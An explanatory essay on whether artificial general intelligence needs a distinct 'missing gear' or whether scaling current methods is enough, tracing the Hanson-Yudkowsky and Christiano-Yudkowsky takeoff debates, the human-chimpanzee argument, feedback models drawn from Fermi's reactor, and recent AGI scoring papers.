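# The Missing Gear for Intelligence: Does General Intelligence Need a New Component, or Is Scaling Enough?

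## The question and the terms it uses

People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about what present AI systems need to reach general intelligence, the ability to do roughly the whole range of cognitive work that people do. Some think these systems lack a particular component, perhaps a small one, and will stay limited until someone adds it. Others think existing methods will be enough, given more computing power, data and training.

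An AI system that can write working software and prove theorems might spend Monday finding out, by trial and error, why one module in a company's code keeps failing. On Tuesday it would start from the same state as on Monday morning, and unless the software around it had saved notes, it would have to find the fault again. This defect matters because a new employee who forgot everything overnight would be of limited use, however clever. People disagree about what kind of defect it is.

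An AI system's failure to retain knowledge over weeks may be a weakness of degree. Later and larger models do well at many things that earlier ones failed at, often with no great change in design, and longer inputs, better notes and more practice at using them could fix memory in the same way. People who believe in scaling give this answer. Scaling means raising compute, data, model size or training time while keeping the basic method the same. Alternatively, it may be that nothing in the present design retains knowledge over weeks, so a bigger system of the same design would forget just as much. On that view the system has a missing gear, like a clock whose hands don't move because one small gear is gone, even though every other part is intact.

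Many people hold views in between. Someone might think that several parts are missing and that each will bring a modest gain. Someone else might think that nothing is missing and still expect a jump, because usefulness may leap once ability passes a certain level (a payoff threshold). A third person might doubt that present methods can reach general intelligence by themselves, but expect them to produce systems good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. A related but stronger idea than the missing gear is the "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough that by itself accounts for most of what makes intelligence general. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page of working notes on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes a secret sauce, which is a huge breakthrough, from a missing gear, which can be a minor final piece.

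### How present systems learn

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to later units. The numbers are called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is how the units connect, and training then sets the weights. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which the network calculates, for each piece of text, how much to draw on each earlier piece.

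Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The network receives an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. (With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.) Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, fact and technique that nobody entered by hand. Formulas called scaling laws describe how the loss falls in a regular way as models grow.

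Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks and receives a score, for example for code that passes its tests or a proof that a checker accepts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. While pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its writers might have, reinforcement learning can push it towards solutions that nobody wrote down, provided the results can be scored.

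Both stages change the weights. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and the computing power it runs on is called inference compute. A developer can use more of it on a hard problem by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by running many attempts and choosing among them.

A model can adapt to information in its current input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, it may decipher a message in an invented code after seeing three others. Monday's discovery about the failing module was in-context learning, so it was lost when the session ended. A harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and context management, can save notes and add them to Tuesday's input. Continual learning, in the full sense, would mean that the system itself acquires new knowledge and skills during use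 and keeps them without losing old ones.

The line between scaling and adding a new component is not sharp. A larger pretraining run is clearly scaling, and a new architecture with a lasting memory is clearly an addition, though it may be a small one. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is harder to classify. The technique is much older than language models, but a model trained this way can do things that its pretrained version did badly. People who consider it scaling will count these gains as evidence that scaling works, while people who consider it a new component will count them as evidence that a component was missing. Some of the disagreement is therefore about classification, which no experiment will settle.

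### What counts as AGI

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive work that people can do. How demanding this standard is depends on which people the system is compared with and what sort of work counts.

Under a loose definition, a system counts as AGI if it is roughly as competent as an ordinary adult at most tasks that can be done on a computer, and observers judge for themselves whether it is. Some think AGI has already arrived by that standard. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed OpenAI's release of o3 in 2025, reports that many prominent commentators called the model a kind of AGI. One of them, the economist Tyler Cowen, said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it.

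Under a demanding definition, a generally intelligent system matches or exceeds people, including specialists, in virtually every domain of interest. Such a system would hardly be "human-level" across the board, because software already outdoes people by a wide margin in many fields. By the time it caught up in its weakest field, it would be far ahead in others.

The forgetful programmer might pass the loose test but would fail the demanding one, because so much skilled work consists of learning a particular workplace, its people and its odd machinery over months. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it lacks anything that general intelligence requires. *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the threshold altogether, arguing that no level of capability has special significance and that AGI will have no immediate effect on the world. On that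 view, one can still ask which component would cure the forgetting, but finding it would not suddenly change the world.

### The debate from 2008 to language models

The argument predates the AI systems it is now about. In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. "Foom" is slang for this kind of runaway improvement, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

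Hanson began the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly improves its own tools until it can take over most industries. He then asked why the nearest real case had come to so little. In 1968, Douglas Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse. The team understood well that computer tools could help build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as the few key ones.

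Yudkowsky answered by listing ways progress can jump. One was insight, a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Another was the cycle, in which a process uses its own output as input. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behavior depended on how many further fissions each fission caused, on average. Although the physics is continuous, a small change in this number can make a large difference. At 0.9994 the reaction cannot sustain itself. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

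Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. According to Hanson's account, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson drew very little from the result. He thought that everything depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If a few are very powerful, one team could find one and race ahead. Hanson expected such insights to be rare, and the abilities of future AI to come mainly from vast mental content and computing resources.

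That last expectation sounds much like today's case for scaling, though crediting Hanson with foreseeing language models would go too far. His examples included Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and he expected the first human-like AIs to be emulations of scanned human brains. Dai and Crowley, in a wiki entry also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, list one more post by Hanson, from 2014.

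Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then took up the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, a slightly worse one will already have transformed the world. He made this view testable by predicting that world output will double within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest to very large effects on the world, and Christiano's version is slow only compared with rival views of it. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing just under 3 percent a year, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

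Late in 2021 MIRI published a series of long written conversations in which Yudkowsky debated Christiano and other researchers. Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), shows how much the debate had changed since 2008. Brain emulation was no longer part of it, because machine learning had advanced much faster. The main example was now GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. Yudkowsky granted that such systems had some breadth, but called it "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". As Alexander describes his position, the first transformative AI would come after someone discovered how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to GPT-3. Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggests, and told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

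The subject of the argument has become much more definite since then. In 2008 the people arguing had to imagine both the system and the insight that would make it work. Now there are widely used models with known abilities and failures, and we can ask whether more training removes each failure. The case for scaling has also become more specific. *The Case for AGI by 2030*, an article from early 2025, names four drivers of recent progress and argues that they will probably continue for at least four more years. It also reports that the heads of the leading laboratories had changed their tone over a few months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the most cautious of those it quotes, had gone from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" in January. Such statements show what these leaders expected, or wanted others to expect, but they are weak evidence about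 whether a component is missing.

### Why forecasters care

The answer matters first for predicting when AGI will arrive. If scaling is enough, a forecaster can extend the trends in compute and performance to estimate a rough date. If a component is missing, those trends may be of little use, because nobody knows how to predict when an unknown component will be discovered. It could take thirty years, or a research group could already have it working.

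The question also bears on how abruptly AGI arrives. If present systems need only one small part, its discovery could change a great deal in a short time, because the data centres, trained models and customers would already be in place. If progress comes from steady increases in scale, or from a hundred modest inventions, there should be many intermediate systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. But steady scaling can also bring abrupt change if it carries a system over a payoff threshold, and the first version of a missing part may work so badly that its effects take years to build up.

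Forecasters call a jump of this kind a discontinuity and measure it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance delivers. The research group AI Impacts writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument that a large discontinuity in AI is more likely than the extremely low base rate for all technologies would suggest. It adds that many thinkers disagree and that it considers the question open.

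The speed of takeoff makes a large practical difference to people who want to prepare. Alexander points out that in a gradual takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to react, so it makes sense to invest in institutions that can steer it. If takeoff were sudden, most people would still be expecting AGI to be decades off, and researchers would have to finish the technical work on keeping such a system safe before they had a comparable one to try their methods on.

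## What a missing gear is

A missing gear is a distinct component, possibly a small one. The other parts of an intelligent system achieve little until it is added, and then they achieve much more. It might be easy or hard to invent, and people might know exactly which part is missing and still be unable to make it.

The image comes from Yudkowsky's December 2008 blog post *Hard takeoff*, which discusses how humans came to do so much more than chimpanzees. He thought the gap lightly suggested a threshold in general intelligence, as in "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The suggestion was only light, he wrote, because the two lineages split long enough ago for many complex adaptations to have evolved since, so the difference could be the sum of many changes.

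### Ideas that resemble it

Rice's *Missing gear for intelligence* ranks three ideas by how much each assumes. The payoff threshold assumes the least because it leaves open what brought the system to the level where its usefulness jumps. In Rice's example, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, one with an IQ of 35 can automate a particular part of it, and the first project to reach 35 outgrows all the others. The missing gear also assumes that the last piece is structurally distinct. "Understanding is discontinuous" assumes the most because it adds that the last piece has to do with understanding. Rice was unsure at one point whether gears and thresholds are logically equivalent.

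A sudden change in what a system makes possible doesn't have to come from a new component. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one of them can reach the next island. The sailors' lives may change a great deal that year, even though the boat has no part that last year's boat lacked.

A secret sauce would produce intelligence largely by itself, with the other parts as details, whereas a missing gear is useful only in combination with the parts already in place. Rice finds Yudkowsky ambiguous between the two. Some of Yudkowsky's writing, about architecture and deep insight, suggests he believes in a secret sauce. But he has also written that a seven-day lead could grow into an unbridgeable gulf between AI projects, which would be odd if the last step had to be a huge conceptual breakthrough. Elsewhere, discussing culture and what feral children lack, he remarked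 that removing a few simple gears, 2 percent of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2 percent.

A universality threshold is the point beyond which an AI that tries to design a better AI keeps finding improvements, and given enough time could reach any level of ability. An AI below the threshold finds a few improvements and stops. Because the threshold concerns what a system can eventually reach, a system could cross it while still being slow, expensive and worse than a person at nearly everything. Christiano relies on this in *Takeoff speeds*, where he argues that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, and the first universal systems will be weak.

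The idea that understanding "clicks" is the vaguest of these. Since every fact about the world bears on others, a mind might pass quickly from understanding little to understanding nearly everything, much as the last third of a crossword goes faster than the first. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure it had any merit. Even if understanding does click, the cause could be one more year of accumulated facts. Rice ranks the click as a special case of the missing gear, which is correct only if a new component causes it.

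### Four questions

People who say that AI "lacks something" are often answering four questions at once: whether a component is absent, whether it is small or large, whether scaling can produce it, and whether its arrival would cause a jump. The answers can vary independently, which is easiest to see in examples from outside AI.

Early guns had a major new component that building bigger crossbows would not have supplied. Yet *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, points out that guns started out worse than the weapons they competed with. The 15th-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate. Progress looked roughly continuous all the way to the rifle.

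Fermi's reactor is the opposite case. Its 57th layer was made of the same uranium and graphite as the other 56, so the pile needed only more material, and adding it produced the jump.

A missing component can also be small and important, yet cause no jump when engineers add it. One of Yudkowsky's candidates for the last step in human evolution was a change in motivation, with more curious individuals applying the brainpower they already had in different directions. If that was the step, he wrote, we should expect AI to be more effective at early stages than human evolution would suggest, without the same discontinuity. This is presumably because its builders can direct it at any problem from the start.

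A missing gear can be small and still be hard to find. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo recalls how the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their book on the limits of simple neural networks. He also notes that researchers have the human brain to copy from but have made little progress in understanding why it works.

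Most of the machinery inside a neural network forms during training, which complicates the question of whether scaling can produce a component. A larger model could have a component that a smaller model trained in the same way lacks. It would then be correct to say both that the small model lacked a gear and that scaling would be enough.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what one measures. Suppose, as AI Impacts does, that guns became a hundred times more useful when their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second, and that existing guns managed 100. Makers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach the higher speed, because buyers would pay for it. Bullet speed would leap, but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts suggests that nuclear weapons followed this pattern, since explosive power per unit of mass leapt but cost-effectiveness did not obviously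 do so. Rice asks whether the argument assumes that people can locate the threshold in advance, and it seems to. A gun maker who doesn't know that usefulness jumps at just over 500 metres per second has no reason to pay to reach that speed. AI companies are in roughly that position. They can see that a system that learned on the job would sell, but not how well it would have to learn before customers replaced their staff with it.

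### Abilities and mechanisms

A missing gear is a mechanism that AI lacks. It differs from a missing ability, which anyone can observe as a failure, such as forgetting Monday's work by Tuesday. Many lists of what AI lacks are lists of abilities. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. Language models have since improved greatly at language comprehension without anyone inventing a separate component for it.

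A gear can also be missing even though adding it would change almost nothing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then a separate adaptation for adding 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until their special cases cover almost every sum they need. They have no general mechanism for addition, but by that stage it would bring them hardly any advantage. A harness that saves notes for a language model may be a similar patchwork, and how much a proper memory would add depends on how much the notes already cover.

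### Multiplying and averaging

How much one absent component matters depends on how the components combine. Components are complements if each raises the value of the others, and substitutes if they can stand in for one another. Multiplication is a simple model of complements. If ten components each work at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and overall performance is their product, performance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one of the ten works at only 0.1, performance falls to 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Restoring that component to 0.9 would multiply performance by nine, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 would only increase performance from 0.039 to 0.043.

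Now suppose overall performance is the average of the ten components, which treats them as substitutes. With one component at 0.1, the average is 0.82, and the same repair raises it to 0.90. Whether the same broken part counts as a missing gear or a weak spot therefore depends on whether we multiply the components or average them.

Much of the dispute between Christiano and MIRI fits this description. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* imagines an AI that is good at perception, language, cumulative learning and finding new actions, but mediocre or bad at managing its own mental activity. The essay suggests that Christiano would probably expect this system to be reasonably capable compared with one that is good at all five, while MIRI would probably expect it to be much less capable. It leans towards Christiano's view, but only on an intuition of uncertain reliability.

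The choice between multiplying and averaging has since come up in attempts to score AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 percent, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, 57 percent. Both score near zero on storing long-term memories. Because the domain scores are added, a perfect memory would bring GPT-5 only ten more points. Yet the paper also compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which treats the parts as complements. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the additive scoring. He observes that a system with 90 percent on processing speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, and he questions whether a system that retains no new information should count as generally intelligent.

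*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ordinary averages with geometric means, which multiply the scores together and then take a root, so that one very low score pulls down the result. On working memory, GPT-5 scores 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combining them. The ordinary average is 43.8 and the geometric mean is 1.9. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the reported 1.9 implies that a tiny number, about 0.0001, replaced the zero. Using 1 instead would have given about 19. Neither kind of average is evidence about how the parts of a mind combine, because whoever designs the score has to assume an answer first.

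Ngo also asks whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in compute makes up for the irregular arrival of new ideas. If they are complements, an idea adds more when it is found later, because there is more compute for it to improve. For example, an insight that doubles what each unit of compute achieves adds ten units of performance to a system that has ten, and a thousand to one that has a thousand. Ngo says he is very uncertain, but his best guess is that the two were substitutes when programmers could save computing time by building in knowledge of a particular domain, and that they are now more likely complements. If he is right, each year of scaling makes any gear that is still missing more valuable.

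### Feedback

One repair can transform a multiplying system only if the repaired part was badly broken, but a tiny change can transform a system with feedback. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the example of Fermi's reactor and its neutron multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is 0.999, a population of a thousand neutrons will probably have died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, about 0.2% higher, there will be about 22 million neutrons after the same number of generations.

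The speed of the growth depends on how long each cycle takes. In Fermi's pile, k was above 1 only because of the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946. The reaction had to wait for these late neutrons to grow, so each doubling took as long as two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories before each improvement would be like the slow pile, and one that could improve by rewriting its own software would be closer to the fast one.

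Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI that works on AI. If each round of improvement yields much less than the last, the process fizzles out. If the returns are just good enough to sustain it, AI contributes to growth that speeds up gradually, much as the world economy's already does. If the returns are far better, there is an explosion. He notes in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* had already given a good reason for this caution, which is that a nuclear pile repeats one reaction endlessly, while nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice.

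Pulling a control rod out another twelve inches finally set off the reaction, so this example has no missing gear. But with feedback, a component that made AI research only slightly more productive would matter enormously if it raised k above 1, and very little if k were 0.5 or already 1.5. Fermi also had some warning. When k is below 1 and neutrons are supplied steadily, the neutron level settles at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at a k of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. His instruments showed the level rising and then flattening out each time the rod moved. He knew what those plateaus meant because he had a theory of the pile, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

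### Two difficulties with the idea

Yudkowsky conceded in *Hard takeoff* that human evolution can't have involved a literal missing gear. A clock stops without one of its gears because its maker designed the other parts around that gear. Evolution couldn't build most of a mind and leave a gap for the rest, because every ancestor of ours had to survive and breed with the parts it had. If a last set of changes did produce a huge leap, we need to explain what they were. Yudkowsky's obvious candidate was reflection, meaning the brain modelling or controlling itself. His other explanation was a cascade, in which modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, which helped to make language possible, which brought politics and made outwitting people more useful. He said this order of events was a guess.

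*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point from the gradualist side. If intelligence needed many complicated parts that were useless until they all came together, evolution would not have produced it. A continuous path to general intelligence therefore exists, but the essay notes that it need not be the easiest one or the one AI developers take.

The concession does not carry over to machines without further argument, because engineers do build things that are useless until the last part is added. But people can easily misjudge which parts are indispensable. The essay's own example is that the makers of the atomic bomb would have had only some mostly useless metal if they had enriched uranium but no way to simulate an implosion. However, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, not by implosion.

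Language models might have a literal missing gear for a reason that never applied to our ancestors. They learn from text written by people, who draw on lasting memories, bodies and years of practice. A model could pick up techniques that rely on a component people have and the model lacks.

The other difficulty is that AI systems don't have to survive alone. In nature, Ngo notes, each organism has to be well-rounded, but people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so it can be very useful without being good at every part of a job. With that help, one weak component lowers overall performance much less. Suppose a person takes over the component that works at 0.1 and does its job at 0.8. Performance rises from 0.039 to 0.31 without any new invention. When someone later invents the missing part and gets it working at 0.9, the assisted system improves by only one eighth, whereas the unassisted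 system would have improved ninefold.

People can't fill every gap, though. AI Impacts observes that drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation, but drivers can't gain a computer's reaction speed while they still do the steering. Similarly, a colleague can brief one forgetful AI programmer every morning but could hardly brief ten thousand. The gap therefore remains if the value lies in running that many.

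### What would show that a gear was missing

Poor performance alone would not show that a gear is missing. Ten components that each work at about 0.72 also multiply to 0.039, the same overall performance as the system with one broken part. But no single repair would help them much, since raising one component to 0.9 improves performance by only a quarter.

The most direct test is to supply the suspected component, leave everything else alone and see how much changes. Researchers can often do this crudely before the real component exists, by having a person fill its role or by writing the information it would supply into the model's input. If an AI programmer with excellent notes on Monday's work still does badly on Tuesday, forgetting was not its main problem. If it now does the work of a good employee, memory was at least a bottleneck, though fixing that might not require a new mechanism.

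Trying the same repair on a weaker and a stronger system would help show whether components are complements or substitutes. In the multiplying model, raising one component from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.31 to the system's performance if the other nine are at 0.9, but only 0.03 if they are at 0.7. In the averaging model, it adds 0.08 in both cases. So if a memory system helped large models far more than small ones, that would be evidence for a missing gear, though large models might also just be better at using notes.

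Testing whether scaling can produce the component requires tracking the particular weakness over several large increases in compute. If the weakness shrinks steadily while the method stays the same, scaling is supplying whatever was absent. If it persists while other abilities improve, the case for a missing mechanism is stronger, though the next increase in scale might still have reduced it. Anyone who proposes a gear should name it beforehand and say roughly how much a system would gain from it and on which tasks, because once a new method works, it is easy to decide that it was the missing part.

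## The argument from the difference between humans and chimpanzees

The best-known evidence for a missing gear is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which are among our closest relatives. Chimpanzees make simple tools, remember where food is and keep track of allies and rivals. Humans do all of this too, and have also built cities, nuclear power stations and spacecraft. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced this difference in ability, a modest change to an AI system might produce a similar one.

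The argument has five steps:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution.
2. The brains of the two species have much the same structure.
3. Human achievements are vastly greater than those of chimpanzees.
4. So a small change in the design of a mind can produce very general ability.
5. AI developers may come upon a change of this kind, and their systems would then become far more capable in a short time.

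In a written exchange in September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he infers a small change from human achievements (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Building the first nuclear plant required solving problems in physics, chemistry and metallurgy that our ancestors had never faced, so selection can't have prepared us for each of them separately. Yet a brain that had evolved for chipping flint axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people could handle them all. Natural selection changes a species by adding a fairly small number of genes. Yudkowsky concluded that a limited number of changes to something like a chimpanzee must be able to produce a wide range of abilities at once.

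He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but less than a tenth of our impact on the world. These are rough figures that nobody measured. He used them to illustrate his main objection to gradualism, that a system with nearly all the parts of a better one may have far less effect. He asked where one could find the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had 95 percent of its ideas, and did a tenth as many transactions.

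The argument's factual premises are more complicated than they seem. Five million years is 200,000 generations at 25 years each, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that this was enough time for many complex adaptations. Our lineage also passed through species such as *Homo erectus*, which he described in 2021 as a slightly worse human. Because those species have died out, the gap between living humans and chimpanzees is wider than any single evolutionary step.

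Achievements are also a poor measure of brains. Our species is hundreds of thousands of years old, but farming is roughly ten thousand years old and the first spacecraft flew less than a century ago. Yudkowsky accepts that later inventions such as writing and science needed no new brain design. A fairer comparison would be between chimpanzees and people of 100,000 years ago, who had brains much like ours and left behind mostly stone tools. Those people still did far more than chimpanzees do, but the gap was much smaller than it is today.

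A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size explained most of the difference in intelligence, the comparison would favour scaling over a missing gear.

### Christiano's reply: selection for other things

Christiano answered the argument in 2018 by asking what natural selection had favoured in chimpanzees. Ngo quotes his answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument.

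A chimpanzee's life hardly depends on technology, science or the accumulation of culture. The skills it does need overlap slightly with the skills needed for these, which is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans. But Christiano argued that because the overlap is so small, we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at all three.

As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that used to bring no advantage may also quickly start to bring a large one. Natural selection can't favour a skill for its future value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge to the next generation barely benefits from doing so, even though human intelligence has been enormously good for groups of people. On this view, evolution never selected for the ability to dominate the world.

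Suppose that selection began to favour toolmaking 100,000 generations ago and has since improved it by one percent of the human level every thousand generations. Toolmaking would stay flat and then shoot up almost vertically on a graph covering the whole history of mammals, but it would be a straight line on a graph of the last 100,000 generations.

Christiano concluded from this that, in general, progress is continuous in whatever a process is optimizing and can be extremely rapid in anything else. He thought the same was true of human technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so usefulness should rise steadily. He granted that something like a change in selection pressure often happens while a single neural network trains, but didn't think it happened to the machine learning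 community as a whole.

Christiano also argued that the prior probability of his story, in which selection changed, limits how far the human case should change our view of intelligence. If ability tends to come in jumps, the probability of a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees is at most 1. If ability grows smoothly, the gap could still appear because selection changed. If that story has probability p and would certainly have produced the gap, then the gap had a probability of at least p even with smooth growth. Observing it can therefore multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/p. If p is 0.5, the odds at most double, but if p is 0.05 they could rise twentyfold. Yudkowsky responded that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior.

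Christiano concedes most of the fourth step, because if simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at science, then small changes in design can sometimes have very large effects. He disagrees mainly with the prediction about AI. He expects developers to look for such changes from the start and adopt them while their systems are still weak in other ways, so no single change arrives late enough to cause a leap.

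### Yudkowsky's answer: the small step exists

Yudkowsky thought it made little difference what selection had been favouring. Evolution did produce humans, and he took this to show that a small enhancement to a design shaped by the problems of chimpanzee life can make it generalize much more widely. In his view, the space of possible designs has places "where you move a bump and get a lump of capability", whether or not anyone is looking for them.

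Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about why chimpanzees can't do our work. Christiano thinks they can't because selection never made them useful. Yudkowsky blames their lack of generality, since a project like a power station involves too many unfamiliar subjects for a mind that has to evolve an adaptation to each.

Yudkowsky's complaint about method was that Christiano showed how evolution differs from AI development, set the human case aside, and then went back to assuming that progress is smooth. He called this an argument from ignorance. He wanted an account of how much ability increased with investment in brains during evolution, and of how that curve would change if people were selecting for general ability. The request was reasonable, but Yudkowsky didn't have an account of how the curve would change either. He had tried to infer something about the curve for human evolution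 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but applying it to machines requires further argument.

Yudkowsky gave an illustration of what the missing gear might be like. He suggested that a chimpanzee already has perception with some control over imagination, a store of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and that adding reflection produces a human. If developers put the same parts together in a machine, they could then make its brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors, which evolution couldn't do. The illustration rests on his 2008 guess about reflection.

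He made concessions too. He expected general ability to grow at least somewhat differently when people aim for it, and said that gradient descent might follow a more gradual path than evolution did. He also found it plausible that the first truly general AI would have a simpler brain than the ape that became human. But it might have strengths that early humans lacked, such as writing code, so it would not necessarily be weak overall.

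The existence of humans proves that a path leads from an ape's mind to a general one, and is evidence that a mind doesn't need separate machinery for each new subject. But we can't infer from it where AI systems are on that path, or whether they are on it at all, because they acquire their abilities differently and can already do many things no chimpanzee could.

The two men also disagreed about what would come just before a jump. Christiano claimed that slightly worse systems come first, and he applied this to self-improvement. If the decisive AI could improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and so would have improved itself first. By the same reasoning, he expected cultural evolution to overtake biological evolution when it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in our lineage's history that had happened, and neither man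 gave a date.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI might be the first to contain "the real core of generality", and Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's loss against its size would look distinctive when a model reached that core. Yudkowsky conceded that they might not, since an AI with the core could at first show no large gain on existing tasks while improving much faster on tasks that few people were paying attention to. Christiano predicted a series of poor coding assistants followed by slightly less poor ones. Coding assistants have since improved through many releases, but the two had not disagreed about this. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if OpenAI's coding model Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone whose view rules out so little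 beforehand shouldn't claim credit for its predictions afterwards. This objection seems right, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo restated the dispute as two questions to which he could assign probabilities. The first is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is whether people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. Christiano's argument needs both answers to be yes. Ngo put the probability of yes at 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. He focused on culture because most intellectual work involves absorbing other people's knowledge and adding to it, and because it is easier to say what the beginnings of culture would look like than the beginnings of science.

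If the answers were independent, the chance that both are yes would be 15 percent. Ngo did not multiply the two probabilities, and he said it felt very difficult to define either question meaningfully. A yes to the question about AI is also a very strong claim, since one neglected change would make the answer no.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* was confused by the question about animals, because answering yes seems to help Yudkowsky. If simple changes would transform a chimpanzee, they might also transform a neural network. The commenter has a point, because a yes helps Christiano only if developers find such changes early. Otherwise, it is a reason to expect a jump.

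Ngo asks why no other animal has anything like human culture. He thinks chimpanzees have pretty good general skills, such as memory and abstraction, and pretty good social skills, such as reading emotions, but seriously lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Physical limits don't fully explain this lack, since parrots can form words and still have no simple language.

The explanation closest to Christiano's is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in animals whose other abilities fell short of ours. Speech is useless without a listener, speakers may lie, and a speaker who shares something true and valuable may get nothing in return. Altruism faces similar obstacles, yet many animals have evolved it, perhaps first among relatives. Ngo found it hard to see why early culture wouldn't have spread in the same way if it was even more useful than altruism.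 He still gave this explanation 45 percent, because he could imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

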